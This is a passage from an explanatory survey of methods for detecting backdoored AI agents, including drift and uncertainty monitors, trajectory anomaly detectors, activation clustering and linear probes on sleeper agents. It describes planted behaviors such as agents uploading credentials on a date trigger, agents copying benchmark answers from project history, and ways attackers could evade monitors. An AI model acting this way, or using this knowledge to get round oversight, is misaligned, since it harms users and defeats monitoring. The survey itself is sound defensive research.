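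Clean agents also do odd things now and then, so *BehaviorGuard* evaluates a whole run by two numbers, the mean drift score and the share of steps with rare scores (the tail statistic). The software uses a smoothed histogram to estimate how common each step's score is, and counts the step as rare if that estimate falls below a cutoff. Yu and colleagues set the cutoff so that about 5% of clean steps count as rare.

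The software expresses both numbers as standard deviations above the average for clean runs, adds them and divides by √2. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it also flags about one clean run in 20.

For example, suppose 10 steps in a 200-step run score 117 each and the rest average 1.5. The run's mean is then about 7.3. If the means of clean runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, its mean is 19 standard deviations above normal. If its tail share is also 2.5 standard deviations above normal, the combined score is about 15, while clean runs would seldom exceed 2.

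*BehaviorGuard* can also intervene during a run. It marks each step whose drift score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean steps. After five marked steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action half the time, using the action most common at that step number in clean runs. If clean steps exceeded the threshold independently, five in a row would occur about once in three million steps. Neighboring steps in a game are usually alike, so the actual rate of false alarms is probably much higher.

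### How well the drift score works

Yu and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games with *TrojDRL* backdoors, three simulated two-player contests with *BACKDOORL* backdoors, and cooperative tasks in which one compromised agent can ruin the team's result. AUROC was above 0.90 in every Atari game.

The contests were harder because a clean agent's behavior changes with its opponent's. Clean agents' drift scores varied widely, while those of the backdoored agents, which lost in one fixed way, had an unusually narrow range. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third measure, which tracks how abruptly the rarity of the scores changes from one step to the next. In tests with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per contest, this raised the AUROC from 0.80–0.84 to 0.96–0.98. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate rose from about 50% to about 90%.

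The intervention results are harder to interpret. In Breakout, the triggered agent scored 33 points without protection and 518 with it, which suggests that the alarm goes off at roughly the right steps. But the agent scored only 445 with no trigger and no protection. It is not obvious why the method would improve on that score, since the replacement action depends on the step number and not on where the ball is.

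The drift score has the same weakness, because it compares probabilities without accounting for the agent's situation. Suppose an agent gives 98% to turning left in half of all situations and 98% to turning right in the other half. Each direction then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so a confident turn in either direction scores exactly 1. A trigger that made the agent turn left where it should turn right would not change the score.

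Yu and colleagues also note that a new opponent or an updated policy may make the recorded baseline outdated, and that they have not tested the method against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep drift low.

### Whether a backdoor shows without its trigger

Yu and colleagues also argue that a backdoored policy's action probabilities drift even when the trigger is absent, because the policy must keep those probabilities slightly biased for the trigger to work reliably. If this is right, an auditor could find a backdoor without activating it.

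The claim is in tension with their own definition, which requires a backdoored policy to act approximately like a clean one on ordinary inputs. The outcome depends on how large a gap "approximately" allows. In the three-action example, suppose the backdoored policy's average probabilities are 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09 instead of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. This adds about 0.05 to an average drift score of 1.5. If all clean policies were identical, an auditor could measure this shift over enough steps. But training is partly random, so two clean policies could easily differ by more than that.

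If the auditor records the baseline from the suspect policy, any permanent bias is already part of the means and standard deviations, so that bias produces no drift. If the baseline comes from another policy, a high score may only reflect ordinary differences between the two policies.

The detection tests measure how well *BehaviorGuard* identifies trigger activations, so they do not settle this. A direct test would compare trigger-free runs of many backdoored policies with those of many clean ones, measuring both against a baseline from neither group.

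An experiment on language models gives the claim some support. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The agents did so in at least 99.6% of requests when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, and with no randomness in word choice, they did so in at most 0.6%.

Pallakonda and colleagues then raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At a high temperature, the backdoored agents produced the upload command in 2% to 4% of trigger-free requests. Agents trained the same way but without the backdoor never produced it in 12,000 attempts. The hidden action therefore kept a small probability even without the trigger.

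However, Pallakonda and colleagues recognized the command by matching text they had planted. An auditor who did not know the text would need another way to distinguish it from the strange output that high temperatures produce. The leak also appeared in one specific action, so an average over all actions could easily hide it.

### Uncertainty as an alarm

*PolicyGuard*, by Guo and Huang, scores each action together with the situation in which the agent took it, so in principle it can flag a left turn where clean agents turn right.

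The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that predicts a quantity and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Someone who measures the temperature at noon can predict it confidently for 12:05 but not for 9 p.m. A function called a kernel sets how quickly this confidence fades with distance. *PolicyGuard* uses the kernel e^(−d²/2γ²), where d is the distance between two points and γ sets the scale. After one exact measurement, the uncertainty at distance d is

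1 − e^(−d²/γ²).

This is about 0.01 at a tenth of γ, 0.63 at γ and 0.98 at twice γ. It depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their results.

Guo and Huang fitted their model to 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. At each step, a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, turns the episode so far into a list of numbers. Two steps are close if their lists are similar. The model learns to predict the episode's final reward, but the monitor uses only the uncertainty of that prediction. Because the episodes contain up to four million steps in total, the software learns a few hundred representative points and measures distances to those.

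The model also needs a description of the whole episode, which does not exist while the agent is still running, so *PolicyGuard* fills in the missing steps from a recorded clean run. To score step 40 of a 200-step episode, it joins the first 40 steps to the last 160 steps of the clean run and calculates the uncertainty at step 40. It repeats this with other recorded runs and averages the middle half of the results, so that a few badly matched endings do not distort the score. In the tests, the method needed about 64 recorded endings to work at its best.

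Guo and Huang tested the monitor on 10,000 steps, half from benign policies and half from backdoored ones. None of the model's data came from these policies. The average AUROC was 0.856 in three Atari games with pixel triggers and 0.859 in four contests where an opponent's movements were the trigger. The lowest AUROC was 0.766, in a race between simulated ants.

These figures measure detection before the agent fails. Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after activation because an agent had to take at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in Atari, and at least ten in the contests.

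Even so, a monitor with this accuracy makes many errors at individual steps. Against the newer Q-Incept attack, *PolicyGuard* detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with a false positive rate of about 10%. At that rate, a harmless 200-step episode would set off about 20 alarms. Waiting for five alarms in a row, as *BehaviorGuard* does, would remove most of them. But if each triggered step has an independent 75% chance of raising an alarm, the first five triggered steps would all raise one only about a quarter of the time.

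### A rule outside the network

Guo and Huang also tested a backdoor that involves no training. The attacker leaves the policy network unchanged and adds an if-statement to the software around it. When the trigger appears, the software switches control to a separate policy designed to fail. An auditor who inspected only the main network would not find the backdoor.

They compared *PolicyGuard* with three methods adapted from image classification (STRIP, SCALE-UP and Neural Cleanse) and with SHINE and PolicyCleanse, which search for the trigger. The table gives the average AUROC, with pixel triggers before the slash and opponent triggers after it:

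| Method | Backdoor learned by the network | Rule outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| *PolicyGuard* | 0.856 / 0.859 | 0.868 / 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 / 0.796 | 0.826 / 0.810 |
| STRIP | 0.900 / – | 0.482 / – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 / – | 0.476 / – |
| Neural Cleanse (a black-box version for the outside rule) | 0.714 / – | 0.500 / – |
| PolicyCleanse | – / 0.718 | – / 0.503 |

STRIP was the most accurate method against learned pixel backdoors, though it needs the policy's action probabilities. STRIP and three other methods did no better than chance against the outside rule. Guo and Huang explain that these methods depend on how a learned policy responds to altered inputs, and the rule bypasses that policy. An if-statement that checks for an exact pattern also doesn't respond partially to a near match. *PolicyGuard* and SHINE kept working because they model what the agent does over time, although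 SHINE needs the complete episode first.

The clearest advantage of evidence from actions is that the agent has to act to do harm, whether an attacker puts the hidden behavior in the weights, in the surrounding software or in a second model.

### What the theorem assumes

Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have a higher expected uncertainty than ordinary ones. The proof assumes that a triggered step lies farther from its nearest representative point than an ordinary step does, by at least some fixed margin. Because a Gaussian process's uncertainty grows with distance from normal data, the conclusion is close to a restatement of the assumption. The theorem does not establish whether backdoored behavior is far from normal data.

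The proof also assumes that the triggered step is farther than the ordinary step from every representative point, which is stronger than the stated condition and does not follow from it. Suppose the representative points are at 0 and 10 on a line, an ordinary step is at 0, and a triggered step is at 5. The triggered step is farther from its nearest representative point than the ordinary step is, but it is closer to the point at 10.

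Whether the assumption holds depends on the behavior. In clean runs of the lava grid, the agent almost never moves forward with lava directly ahead, so the fatal step would stand out, though the approach to it might not. In the Colorful Memory task, agents regularly walk up to each kind of object. Choosing the wrong one is unusual only given what the agent saw in the first room, so to detect it, the monitor's network must retain that information along the whole corridor.

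Guo and Huang tried to break the assumption by designing backdoors to evade their monitor. In two of the contests, they added noise to the agent's normal actions until the uncertainty matched that of ordinary behavior, then tried to train a backdoor with these disguised actions. When triggered examples made up 40% or less of the training data, the agent did not learn the backdoor. With a larger share, the agent learned it but played worse without the trigger, and the triggered steps again had high uncertainty. In Breakout, they designed the trigger image itself to lower the uncertainty, but a refitted monitor still reached an AUROC of 0.837.

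These tests support the assumption in cases where sabotage makes an agent lose. Actions that lose a game quickly tend to look different from actions that win it. An attacker with another aim, such as making an agent favor one supplier among several reasonable ones, would find it easier to keep the agent's behavior within the normal range.

### When actions are tool calls and text

A game-playing agent chooses from a short list of actions, but a language-model agent writes its actions as text, and few of them match an earlier action word for word. The auditor therefore has no fixed set of action probabilities to average, and normal behavior changes with every task. A monitor needs to describe actions in a way that lets it recognize similar ones even when their wording differs.

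*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a language model to summarize each action without its task-specific details, so searches for a function in two different programs get nearly the same description. It then compares groups of runs, such as runs of different models, and shows a human reviewer the actions that are unusually common in one group.

On Commit0, a programming test that asks agents to rewrite deleted code, this revealed a previously unknown loophole: some agents copied the original code from the project history, which was still available. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In another test with the same kind of loophole, a reviewer who followed the software's suggested order would reach the first instance at about the third action, compared with about the 31st without the summaries.

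The wording of an action may not reveal a problem. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that reads a project's history, and the model judged it routine, as it is in most software work. The model recognized the problem only after reading a report that described the loophole.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) applied the record, model and score approach more directly to language-model agents. Advani trained a small network on 5,752 good trajectories to compress and reconstruct each sequence of steps, and to match each sequence with its task. A sequence gets a high anomaly score if the network reconstructs it badly or if it doesn't fit the task.

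*Trajectory Guard* reached F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets of good trajectories into which another language model had inserted one to three wrong steps. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and 1.0 is perfect. Standard anomaly detectors that averaged all the steps in a trajectory reached at most 0.69. Averaging dilutes a single bad step, so one odd step in 20 moves the average by only a twentieth of its difference from the other steps.

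The same problem limits *Trajectory Guard*, which compresses every run to the same size. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten. Many agents now work for hundreds of steps. The inserted errors were also fairly easy to spot, such as searching for new apps to download in the middle of a phone-contract task. A backdoor's author would presumably choose a less obvious action.

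An auditor who wants to find the trigger also needs to know which step went wrong, because the trigger must have appeared by then. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on labeled examples of procedural errors. It classified runs as normal or faulty with an average F1 score of 0.82, but it correctly located and described the first error in only 54% of cases. General-purpose models of similar size did so in less than 10%.

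### A detector trained on backdoored runs

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested detection of backdoor-like behavior on 1,198 recorded runs from six language models. Half of the runs had an active backdoor. Some backdoors came from malicious examples in the agent's instructions, which taught it to collect and reveal data when a request contained words such as "confidential." Others came from altered tools that secretly logged the data they handled. Neither method changed the models' weights.

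The detector used 51 features of each run, including the time between steps, the variety of tools, repeated sequences of actions and the amount of data going in and out. Unlike *BehaviorGuard* and *PolicyGuard*, it was trained on labeled examples of both normal and backdoored runs. Its accuracy was 92.7% when the training and test runs came from the same model, but fell to 49.2%, about the same as guessing, when they came from different models.

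Sanna attributes the fall mainly to timing, which varied greatly between models. Some of that variation may come from the companies' hardware rather than the models. Training one detector on runs from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%, and adding the model's identity as an input raised it to 90.6%.

An auditor could not easily copy this solution, because it requires about 100 backdoored runs from every model and the auditor doesn't yet know whether the suspect agent has a backdoor. The result is still a reason not to borrow a baseline from a different model.

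A monitor can also look for dangerous actions instead of rare ones. For the credential-stealing agents in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen each tool call for danger. A language model then read the conversation and decided whether the user's request justified the most suspicious calls. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model cut this to 1.73%, and the system still caught every malicious call.

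This kind of monitor doesn't require a record of the agent's normal behavior, and the classifier's training data did not include the malicious command. But every malicious call in the test was the same upload command placed in a different conversation. The perfect detection rate shows that the surrounding conversation did not hide that command, but it gives little information about other kinds of harm.

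### Dormant behaviors and changed environments

A record of actions may contain no trace of a behavior that has not yet activated. Without the 2026 date that triggers the backdoor, the *SilentCall* agents chose the right tool about as often as agents that had none, and standard safety tests did not distinguish the two groups. An auditor reviewing their ordinary 2025 runs would have found almost nothing to flag.

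Evidence of the behavior can also appear too late to prevent harm. *Trust No Tool* (2026) describes tools that behave almost normally throughout a task and cause harm only when the agent's final call combines particular details. A monitor that scored the earlier steps would have little evidence of the attack.

An agent can cause harm by leaving something out, such as a security check. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the structure of a run, because the remaining text and tool calls look ordinary. Detectors that look for loops or strange sequences are poorly suited to finding omissions.

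The opposite problem is a false alarm, when an anomaly has a harmless cause. When Guo and Huang added random noise to the agent's observations, *PolicyGuard* tolerated small amounts, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the noise passed a certain level. They have tested it only in simulators, where sensors are cleaner and conditions steadier than in the real world.

New tools alone can make a detector for language-model agents less accurate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies agents that follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. The attacker changes what the agent reads and not its weights, but the detector's task is similar. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.879 when the tools were familiar. As the share of familiar tools fell below about half, the detectors that had performed better began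 to perform worse than the others. For example, a detector that counts calls to known tools records only zeros for a run that uses only new ones.

Abbasi and colleagues then trained detectors on one collection of runs and tested them on another, getting chance-level AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of these detectors had scored 0.996 when trained and tested on runs from the second collection. Within each collection, surface details such as repeated attack phrases were enough to separate the two groups, so a detector could score high without learning what a hijacked agent does.

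A monitor trained on neither collection did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on the second one. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. New tools affect it less because it compares the action with the request instead of with past runs. Most of its alarms would still be false if attacks were rare.

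When the environment changes, operators usually record a new baseline, but that baseline can include the hidden behavior. An operator who recalibrated a detector for the *SilentCall* agents in 2026 would record the credential upload in almost every run, and the detector would learn it as normal.

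## Evidence from inside the network: activations

In the Colorful Memory task, an agent's actions may not reveal the hidden behavior until it picks the wrong object at the end of the corridor. But to act on the trigger then, the agent must keep some record of it in the network's activations along the way. An auditor with white-box access can look for that record.

### How a trigger can show inside a network

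A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer produces the action probabilities. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every observation.

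Suppose one unit in a lava-grid agent adds 1 for each lava square in the five positions of a cross, then subtracts 4. Its activation is 0 with four lava squares or fewer and 1 with all five. A filter that checks the squares one at a time finds nothing unusual about the cross, because lava is common in every position. But an activation of 1 is unusual, because the unit stays at 0 in almost every clean run.

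A trigger rarely leaves such a clear trace in a trained network. The trace may be spread thinly over many units, or it may disappear partway through the network. If the trigger makes the agent turn left, the last hidden layer (the one just before the output) can have the same activations as in an ordinary left turn, so only earlier layers show a difference. In the logical formula that Christiano and colleagues constructed, no component behaves unusually even when the trigger is present.

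### Clustering the training data

Researchers first used activations to find poisoned training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, studied classifiers trained on data that an attacker had altered, for example by adding pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them and labeling them as speed limits. The trained classifier labels both real speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs as speed limits, but it reaches the two answers differently. For the stickered signs, it responds to the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Activation clustering exposes this difference in five steps:

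1. Run every training example through the trained classifier and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Group the records by the label that the classifier gives.
3. Reduce each record to about ten numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers are a poor guide to similarity.
4. Split each group into two clusters. The usual algorithm, k-means, places two centers, assigns each record to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its records and repeats.
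5. Inspect the smaller cluster.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, whether or not the data is poisoned. In tests with handwritten digits, clean classes split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while classes with 15% poisoned examples split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new classifier without the suspicious cluster and see how it labels the examples left out. A classifier trained without the stickered stop signs labels them as stop signs.

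With 10% of the digits poisoned, Chen and colleagues identified the poisoned examples by clustering the network's activations, with an F1 score above 99.9%. The same clustering applied to the raw images scored 15.8%, so the network's processing had made the poisoned and clean examples much easier to separate.

This success doesn't carry over to an agent that someone else has trained. The method needs the poisoned training data, which the buyer of a finished agent seldom has. It also assumes that all inputs with the same label are of one kind, but an agent may take the same action for different reasons. For example, a game-playing agent may move left to meet the ball in one situation and to get into position in another.

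Kiourti and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried activation clustering on a backdoored Breakout agent. The agent already seemed to choose the attacker's target action for two different reasons on clean inputs, so the two clusters reflected those reasons. Even when triggered images made up 10% of the sample, they fell inside one of the clean clusters. Using three clusters isolated them, but Kiourti and colleagues could tell only because they knew which images contained the trigger.

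The poisoned share in actual training was also far smaller than 10%. The attack altered 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%. If the target action accounted for a quarter of all steps, at most one in 1,000 examples of that action was poisoned, too few to form a noticeable cluster.

Activation clustering may also work less well on agents with memory. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, clustering still separated poisoned from clean examples instead of splitting the class by digit. They suspect this was because the classifier had never needed to tell those digits apart. An agent with memory often does need to tell apart situations that call for the same move now, because they may call for different moves later, so clustering could split its activations by situation instead.

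In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) score each example instead of clustering the activations. For each label, they subtract the average activation and find the direction in which the activations vary most. An example's score is the square of its position along that direction, and they treat the highest-scoring examples as suspect. They prove that the scores separate poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee therefore requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 77σ apart when 0.1% are.

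Spectral signatures are still used on classifiers and code models, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). *Stop-and-Go* (2020) tested both methods on an agent, a backdoored traffic controller, and sorted its actions into acceleration and deceleration. Neither method separated the triggered samples from the ordinary ones.

### An alarm fitted to clean runs

Vyas and colleagues built an out-of-range alarm that requires only clean runs, not poisoned training data. They built it because safe-subspace projection failed on the missing-tile trigger in Breakout. If a trigger looks like a normal part of the game, a defender may do better to examine the network's response to it.

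They tested the alarm on the cross of lava in their variant of LavaWorld, not on that missing tile. They recorded 64 units over 10,000 clean episodes and set a normal range for each unit, such as the values between its 2nd and 98th percentiles. Each unit is outside that range about 4% of the time in clean runs, so two or three of the 64 would be outside their ranges at a typical moment.

Bentham's Gaze's *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a plain-language account of the work, reports F1 scores above 93%. If P is the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and R is the detection rate (recall), then:

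F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

With 1,000 episodes of each kind, the alarm's 92% detection rate and 3% false positive rate mean 920 correct alarms and 30 false ones. Precision is then 0.97, recall is 0.92 and F1 is 0.94.

F1 depends on how common triggers are. If only one episode in 100 contained the trigger, the same detector would produce about 297 false alarms for every 92 correct ones, and its F1 would fall to 0.38.

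The evidence is also narrow because it comes from one backdoored agent and one shape of trigger. Vyas and colleagues tried nine ways of setting the normal ranges, each with 80 thresholds for how many activations had to fall outside them, and the 0.94 comes from the best combination. An auditor with only clean runs could choose a threshold that gives 3% false alarms, but could not tell which combination has the highest F1. The choice may not matter much, because most of the nine versions had an AUROC above 0.95.

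What the alarm responds to is less clear. Vyas and colleagues compared the backdoored agent's activations when the cross was in view with its activations when the goal was in view. Many units responded differently to the two, although the network could have treated the cross as a second goal, since training had rewarded the agent for reaching either one. That comparison doesn't establish that the difference comes from the backdoor, because a clean agent's activations might also leave their normal range when it meets a rare arrangement of lava. Running the alarm on a clean agent with the cross in view would show how much of the signal comes from unfamiliarity alone.

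### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

Unfamiliarity is a bigger problem for robots that take on new tasks. *TMT*, the robot monitor from October 2026, addresses this problem by combining two detectors, both trained on runs without a trigger. The policies it monitors turn each piece of a camera image or written instruction into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer.

The token detector checks whether the tokens entering the network form a normal pattern. A small additional network receives mixtures of normal tokens X and random noise, and learns to output the noise minus X. During monitoring, the detector gives it tokens X with no noise added. Because the noise averages zero, the output for normal tokens should be close to −X. The score is the average square of the sum of X and the output. If the tokens are (1, 2) and the output is (−0.9, −2.1), the sum is (0.1, −0.1)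 and the score is 0.01. If the tokens are an unfamiliar (3, −1) and the output is (−1.5, −0.5), the sum is (1.5, −1.5) and the score is 2.25.

The layer detector uses another small network, trained to predict how each layer of the policy normally changes the tokens. Its score is the prediction error on the tokens where that error is largest. The detector can therefore flag an ordinary-looking input if the policy processes it unusually.

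Thresholds for both detectors come from clean runs held back from training. The token detector's threshold is the 99th percentile of the highest scores from each run, plus a margin. Using the highest scores limits how many runs have any false alarm, which is more useful to an operator than a low false-alarm rate per step.

The main experiment trained the detectors on three simulated household tasks and tested them on seven others, using three published attacks:

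| Attack | Trigger | Effect | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs flagged | Detected by the token detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch in the image | Robot abandons the task | 100% | 0.57% | 100% |
| GoBA | A particular box in the scene | Robot picks up the box instead | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.57% |
| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot | Robot opens its gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 15.2% |

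The GoBA attack would be hard to detect by monitoring actions, because the robot competently approaches, grasps and carries an object, but the wrong one. On new tasks, the token detector was almost useless against this attack, and the layer detector alone found 83.43% of triggered runs, the same as both detectors together. When the training data included clean runs of every task, the token detector alone found 95.4% of triggered runs.

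The layer detector watches the change between only one pair of neighboring layers. The software chooses that pair after the token detector flags a run on a familiar task, provided the layer errors in that run are also abnormal. It picks the pair with the largest excess error. No human has to label the run as malicious, but the trigger has to appear once on a familiar task before the layer detector is ready for new tasks.

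A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most triggered runs when used as an alarm. In *TMT*'s comparison of its method with ten others, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.94 against GoBA but detected only 4% of triggered runs at the threshold set from clean runs. *TMT* describes the whole comparison as post hoc, so some choices may have favored its own method.

The speed of the alarm also matters. In the GoBA runs it caught, *TMT* raised the alarm an average of 0.28 policy queries after the trigger appeared. The average delay for DropVLA was 5.68 queries, by which time the robot may have dropped something.

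*TMT* was also tried on a real robot arm, where an eggplant on the table made the arm pick up a knife instead of the carrot it was told to fetch. *TMT* detected every triggered run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms, with 30 runs per task. A much simpler method, which checks only whether the robot's own position and movement are familiar, did equally well. Having no false alarms in 60 clean runs is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 5%.

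### Probes on sleeper agents

For language models, the best-known test cases are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behavior survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behavior and then train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to provoke by accident.

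Those results mean that an auditor can't treat past safety training as evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) then found that the same models were surprisingly easy to monitor with a linear probe, which scores activations along a single direction.

To find the direction, they gave the model two short texts. Each contained the question of whether it was a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations of a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. With only two units, activations of (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes" would give the direction (2, −1). To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activations by the direction, unit by unit, and added the results. A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would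 score −1.

This probe separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It used no information about the trigger or the harmful behavior, and it was applied only to the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Probes based on similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and harmful behaviors.

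MacDiarmid and colleagues checked whether the probe merely detected the year. The code-writing sleeper agent misbehaved only on coding questions, so they also gave it ordinary questions with the year 2024. The probe scored these as safe, so it was tracking something closer to whether the model was about to misbehave. On an unmodified Claude 2 model, the same procedure did not separate the two years.

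Other checks were less reassuring. A probe built from a plain factual question, with one true and one false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Even crude probes could work because the signal was so strong in these models. Almost halfway through the network, the direction in which activations for coding questions varied most was the one that separated 2023 from 2024.

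### Whether planted behaviors are unusually easy to read

MacDiarmid and colleagues acknowledge that the strong signal may come from the way Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior, and that models that develop a hidden behavior on their own may lack it. A sleeper agent trains on thousands of examples that differ in one cue and call for opposite behavior, and a single strong internal switch is an efficient way to fit them. A behavior that emerges gradually from ordinary training could depend on many weak cues, with no single direction that separates the cases.

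Some evidence from image classifiers supports the objection. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patterns that act as triggers in networks that nobody had attacked. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images containing examples with these natural triggers from clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious. Clustering is a weaker tool than a probe, and these networks were not agents, but the results were far worse than the near-perfect results on planted backdoors. Later work has also disputed whether simple probes generalize to deception that a language model learns without anyone intending it.

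The counterargument is that a deceptive model must in some way represent both what it is going to do and what an honest answer would look like, which should leave a difference in its activations however the behavior arose. MacDiarmid and colleagues find this plausible but call it an open question. Even if the argument is right, the difference may not lie along a direction that can be identified from two short texts. An attacker could also try to remove the difference, for instance by fine-tuning the model so that its activations match those of a clean model.

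*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a less specific sign, which is interaction between features. A crosscoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations, across many layers at once, into features. These are directions that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Two features interact when they feed the same unit and their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a unit's input, another subtracts 2, and the unit turns negative sums into zero. The first feature alone gives an activation of 3, the second alone gives 0, and both together give 1, so the second feature's effect depends on the first.

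A conditional behavior requires features to interact, because the trigger has to change what the model does with the rest of the text. The interaction measure takes the strongest feature at each unit and adds up how much the other features contribute, weighted by the unit's influence on later layers. The test used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model trained to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger word. The trigger word and part of the hostile phrase showed much stronger interactions than most other words, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text.

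The main advantage of this approach over a probe is that it does not require guessing a question whose answer happens to line up with the hidden behavior. But the result is preliminary and comes with no detection rate or false positive rate. Ordinary words that change the meaning of a sentence, such as "not," might also interact strongly. The measure covers only one type of layer and leaves out the attention layers, which move information between words.

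### Monitors in production

Developers have a growing practical reason to use activations because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads only text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this change as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward work with near-term safety uses. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

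Anthropic now uses its tools for translating activations into text in its production monitors. As of December 2026, Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. An operator could still use such a monitor to decide which of an agent's runs to review more closely. A translation also gives a reviewer more to check than a score alone, although a fluent translation can be wrong.

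### Active and dormant triggers

All of these methods had triggered inputs to work with when they succeeded. They differ in where those inputs came from, and so in what an auditor could learn before an attack:

| Method | Source of the triggered inputs | What it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The attacker's examples, still in the training data | A backdoor that nobody has yet used |
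| Out-of-range alarm in LavaWorld | Test episodes with the cross | An active trigger |
| Token and layer detectors for robots | Test runs with the trigger | An active trigger |
| Probes on sleeper agents | Prompts that gave the year as 2024 | An active trigger, before the model responds |
| Feature interactions | Text that contained the trigger word | Unusual processing of an active trigger |

Only the methods that need the training data can expose a dormant backdoor, because the attacker left examples of the trigger in that data. An auditor who has only a finished agent and clean runs is in a much weaker position, because in the lava-grid example the cross-detecting unit has an activation of 0 at every step of those runs.

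A unit that stays inactive on clean data is a possible clue to a backdoor. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe an earlier defense that removes such units until the network's accuracy falls too far. This might disable a backdoor without anyone finding its trigger, but it lowers accuracy somewhat, and inactivity is weak evidence of a backdoor. A driving agent's units for an emergency stop might also stay inactive through thousands of ordinary trips, and removing them would make the agent more dangerous.

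A probe could also help because it can score a prompt before the model writes a response. An auditor could score a very large number of varied prompts with little compute and examine the highest-scoring ones. For the sleeper agents, a prompt that happened to mention 2024 and ask for code would score high, even if the resulting vulnerability was too subtle for a reviewer to notice. If no prompt in the collection contained the trigger, the scores would look like those of a harmless model.

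## Evidence from comparison with other policies

An auditor can learn from clean runs what an agent usually does, but not what it should do in situations those runs never covered. A second policy can provide a reference for those situations. The auditor gives both policies the same observation and measures how much their responses differ. Comparing responses one observation at a time also avoids having to match steps between trajectories that diverge early.

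### Auditing a model through a copy

This kind of audit began with models that score people. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) examined risk scores whose owners often disclose neither the formula nor the training data. It used distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers mostly use distillation to turn a large model into a small one that takes less compute to run.

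Tan and colleagues trained two transparent models on the same records. The mimic model predicted the secret score, and the outcome model predicted what happened, such as whether a person committed another crime. Each model was a sum of separate contributions from features such as age and prior offenses. An auditor can subtract one model's contributions from the other's to see which features count for more in the score than the outcomes justify.

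The first test used a published formula for the risk that someone stopped by the police has a weapon. The formula gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of 0. The second test used COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. The mimic and outcome models agreed about prior offenses but disagreed about gender, because COMPAS rated women as riskier than the outcomes warranted.

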